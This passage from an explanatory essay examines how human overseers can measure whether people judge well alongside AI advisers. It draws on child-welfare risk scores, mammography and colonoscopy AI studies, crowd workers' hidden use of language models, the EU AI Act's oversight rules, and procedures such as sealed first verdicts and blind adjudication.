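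De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones workers had seen. Workers investigated 66 percent of all cases labelled mandatory, but only 57 percent of those mislabelled as mandatory. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of those whose score should have been higher and around 30 percent of the rest. After visiting the families, investigators opened a case for more than half of those whose scores were too low and for 15 percent of the others. The workers therefore seem to have been right not to rely on the displayed score alone.

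They could do so because they still had the call itself and the correct records, which the software had misread. They had also learned the job before the tool existed. They did less well with scores that were too high, showing clear skepticism only at the top of the scale. They may not have noticed any errors, since a worker who decided from the call and the records and barely looked at the score would have left much the same pattern. But De-Arteaga and colleagues show that decisions followed the scores more closely after the tool arrived, so the workers as a group were not ignoring it.

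### What working records leave out

None of these records shows what the same worker would have decided about the same family without a score. Workers investigated 58 percent of the cases that the tool would have labelled mandatory before it was introduced, and 71 percent afterwards. But these were different families, and the workers in the later period could see a score. The American mammography study also doesn't show what the same reader would have decided about the same mammogram without assistance.

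The right answer is also unknown in many cases. A screening program learns quickly whether a woman it recalled has cancer, but may wait years to learn about a woman it sent home. A welfare agency may never learn what happened to a child whose family it didn't visit. Overseers who look only at known outcomes will therefore see the false alarms people raised much more clearly than the real problems people dismissed.

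Changes in the rate of disagreement over time are also ambiguous. If radiologists reject 30 percent of an AI's findings in its first year and 12 percent in its second, they may have learned when it is right, or they may have stopped checking. Finding out which happened would require comparing their decisions with the correct answers and with what they would have decided without the AI.

The German alerts come closest to providing the missing unaided judgment, because each radiologist had to judge the mammogram before an alert could appear. But that judgment was not fully unaided. The software had already tagged more than half of the examinations as normal in the radiologist's worklist, so the absence of a tag was a hint.

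### Whether anyone still judges unaided

Unaided judgment is a useful check only if people can still judge well without AI. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish clinics that had begun using AI to find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. In the three months before the clinics introduced AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of patients. In the three months afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4 percent of the patients they examined without AI.

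The doctors may have come to rely on the AI to direct their attention. But the study compared different patients at different times, and critics pointed out that the clinics had become much busier, with 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second. Tired doctors could find fewer adenomas without having lost any skill. The results from colonoscopies that used AI support this objection, since doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of those patients, also below the original rate. Either the AI was not much help or something else had changed. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill these doctors had practised for years.

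Whatever the cause, the AI's measured effect depends on the baseline. An overseer who compared aided and unaided colonoscopies after the AI was introduced would conclude that it raised detection by about 3 percentage points. Compared with the doctors' earlier unaided work, detection with AI was about 3 points lower. An overseer should therefore measure unaided performance before introducing an adviser and keep measuring it afterwards. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask a related question, whether workers who start after a tool is in place will ever learn to read the raw records well enough to notice a wrong score.

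It is hard to know whether an online rater's judgment is unaided. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veniamin Veselovsky, Manoel Horta Ribeiro and Robert West paid people to summarize medical abstracts and estimated that 33 to 46 percent of them had used a language model. A follow-up, *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* (2023), found a rate of about 30 percent. Asking people not to use a model and making it harder to copy and paste cut that rate by about half.

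Those tasks involved writing, which a language model makes much quicker. Raters who only have to choose "accurate" or "inaccurate" would save less time by using one, but they leave no text for a detector to examine. AI tools have become far more common since 2023, so the old percentages are a poor guide to current practice.

When supposedly unaided raters secretly consult the AI, comparing them with aided raters understates the AI's influence. Suppose advice raises accuracy by 10 percentage points, but 30 percent of the unaided group secretly consults the same AI. The comparison will show a gain of only about 7 points. More seriously, if the AI is wrong and these raters agree with it, the overseer may count their judgments as independent confirmation.

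### What the law requires and what the public accepts

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act sets rules for human oversight of high-risk AI systems, a category that includes many systems used in policing, courts and medicine. Providers must design each system so that its overseers can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it.

The stricter requirement of verification by two people applies only to remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

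The Act as adopted in 2024 would have applied these rules from 2 August 2026 to systems in listed areas such as policing and justice, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Amendments known as the Digital Omnibus postpone the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

Article 14's requirement of awareness of automation bias is modest, since warnings worked unreliably in Vicente and Matute's experiments. The article does not require anyone to record an unaided verdict or measure how often people accept wrong advice. Two people who check a face match separately can't influence each other, but both know the system's conclusion before they start, so it may mislead them in the same way.

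The Act also requires institutions that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with suitable training, authority and support. In a court, that could be the judge who receives the system's recommendation. Banks (2026), in *Judges-in-the-loop?*, argues that the task is too big for those judges alone. They would have to monitor the system while deciding the case, and they can learn little from a single case about how often the system is wrong or how often they follow its errors.

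Public opinion may not push institutions to go beyond minimal human review. In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) asked 7,651 people in two experiments to evaluate decisions about sentencing, bail and arbitration. Participants considered an algorithm's decisions less fair than a human's. The gap disappeared when a human reviewed the algorithm's recommendation and had the final say, even if the review was minimal. This closed the gap completely among White and conservative participants but only partially among Black liberals.

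Chen and colleagues warn of "human-washing", in which nominal oversight makes a flawed algorithm look legitimate. Participants judged fairness rather than accuracy, and people may reasonably value having a person accountable for the decision. But an overseer can't treat public confidence in a human reviewer as evidence that the reviewer catches mistakes.

### Procedures for the overseer, and what they cost

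An overseer can collect unaided verdicts by withholding the AI's advice on a random sample of cases, as in the Madrid consultation trial. The computer must choose the sample, because people who choose for themselves may use the AI on easier cases, as the German radiologists did. Withholding advice also gives people regular practice without it, which may help preserve their skill.

Withholding advice to measure its benefit deprives some cases of help. Suppose advice raises accuracy from 70 to 75 percent, and the overseer withholds it from 500 cases a month. About 25 more verdicts will be wrong each month. If the overseer then establishes the right answers for those 500 cases and for 500 aided ones, the estimated benefit has a margin of error of about 5.5 points, so one month is not enough to detect a 5-point gain reliably. Four months would halve the margin but lead to about 100 more wrong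 verdicts. That may be acceptable when raters are checking chatbot answers, but in cancer screening, if AI finds one more cancer per 1,000 women, withholding it from 5,000 women would mean missing about five cancers.

Sealing the first verdict avoids that loss. The judge records a verdict that nobody can edit. The software then reveals the advice and stores any revision separately. This makes every changed verdict visible while still giving the judge the adviser's help on every case. The software should also hide the first verdict from the adviser, which might otherwise repeat it.

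Sealing can take extra time and may make people reluctant to revise, as with the veterinary radiologists in Fogliato and colleagues' experiment. An overseer can save time by interrupting the judge only when the adviser disagrees. In Eisemann and colleagues' study, radiologists saw alerts on fewer than 1 percent of the examinations in the AI group. They took a median of 99 seconds to read a mammogram that the AI rated highly suspicious, compared with 30 seconds for one it rated neither normal nor highly suspicious. Some of that difference must come from harder cases. But the alerts appeared only when radiologists had found nothing, not when they had raised a false alarm, so the overseer would learn about changes in only one direction.

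When the sealed and revised verdicts differ, the overseer can send the case to an adjudicator who doesn't know which verdict the AI influenced. The adjudicator should either decide before seeing the verdicts or see them unlabeled and in random order. Even without labels, the adjudicator may recognize the AI-influenced verdict if the reasons attached to it read like the AI's. In Warren and colleagues' study, arbitrators could not be blinded to the source because the AI's marks appeared on the X-rays, while the human readers' opinions were on paper.

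Adjudication takes a lot of time. Warren and colleagues assume that an arbitration takes five times as long as a single reading. If 12 percent of verdicts change and all of them go to adjudication, the extra work equals 60 percent of the original reading. Replacing a human reader with AI can save enough time to offset this. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, using AI as the second reader increased arbitration readings by 60.3 percent but reduced total reading time by 32.1 percent. An overseer who keeps all the human judges and adds an adviser doesn't get these savings.

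Blinding also hides useful information from the arbitrator. If an AI can't see earlier X-rays, an arbitrator who knows that a flag came from the AI has a good reason to check them. The overseer could collect a blind verdict first, then reveal the source and record any revision. That would take still more time, so it may be practical only for a sample of cases.

A cheaper experiment would show adjudicators the AI's flags, naming the source in a random half of cases and hiding it in the rest. If they dismissed many more of the labelled flags, the label would be affecting their decisions. If they dismissed both equally often, fainter signs of disease would be the better explanation for results like those in Sweden. The overseer would still need to follow up the women whose flags were dismissed to find out which set of decisions had been right.

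Adjudicators who see only disputed cases will never find errors that everyone agreed on. In ScreenTrustCAD, neither radiologist nor the AI flagged 49,502 of the women, so these women's cases never reached the consensus discussion. Checking a random sample of such cases would reveal some of these shared errors, but when errors are rare, the overseer may have to pay for thousands of extra readings to find a handful.
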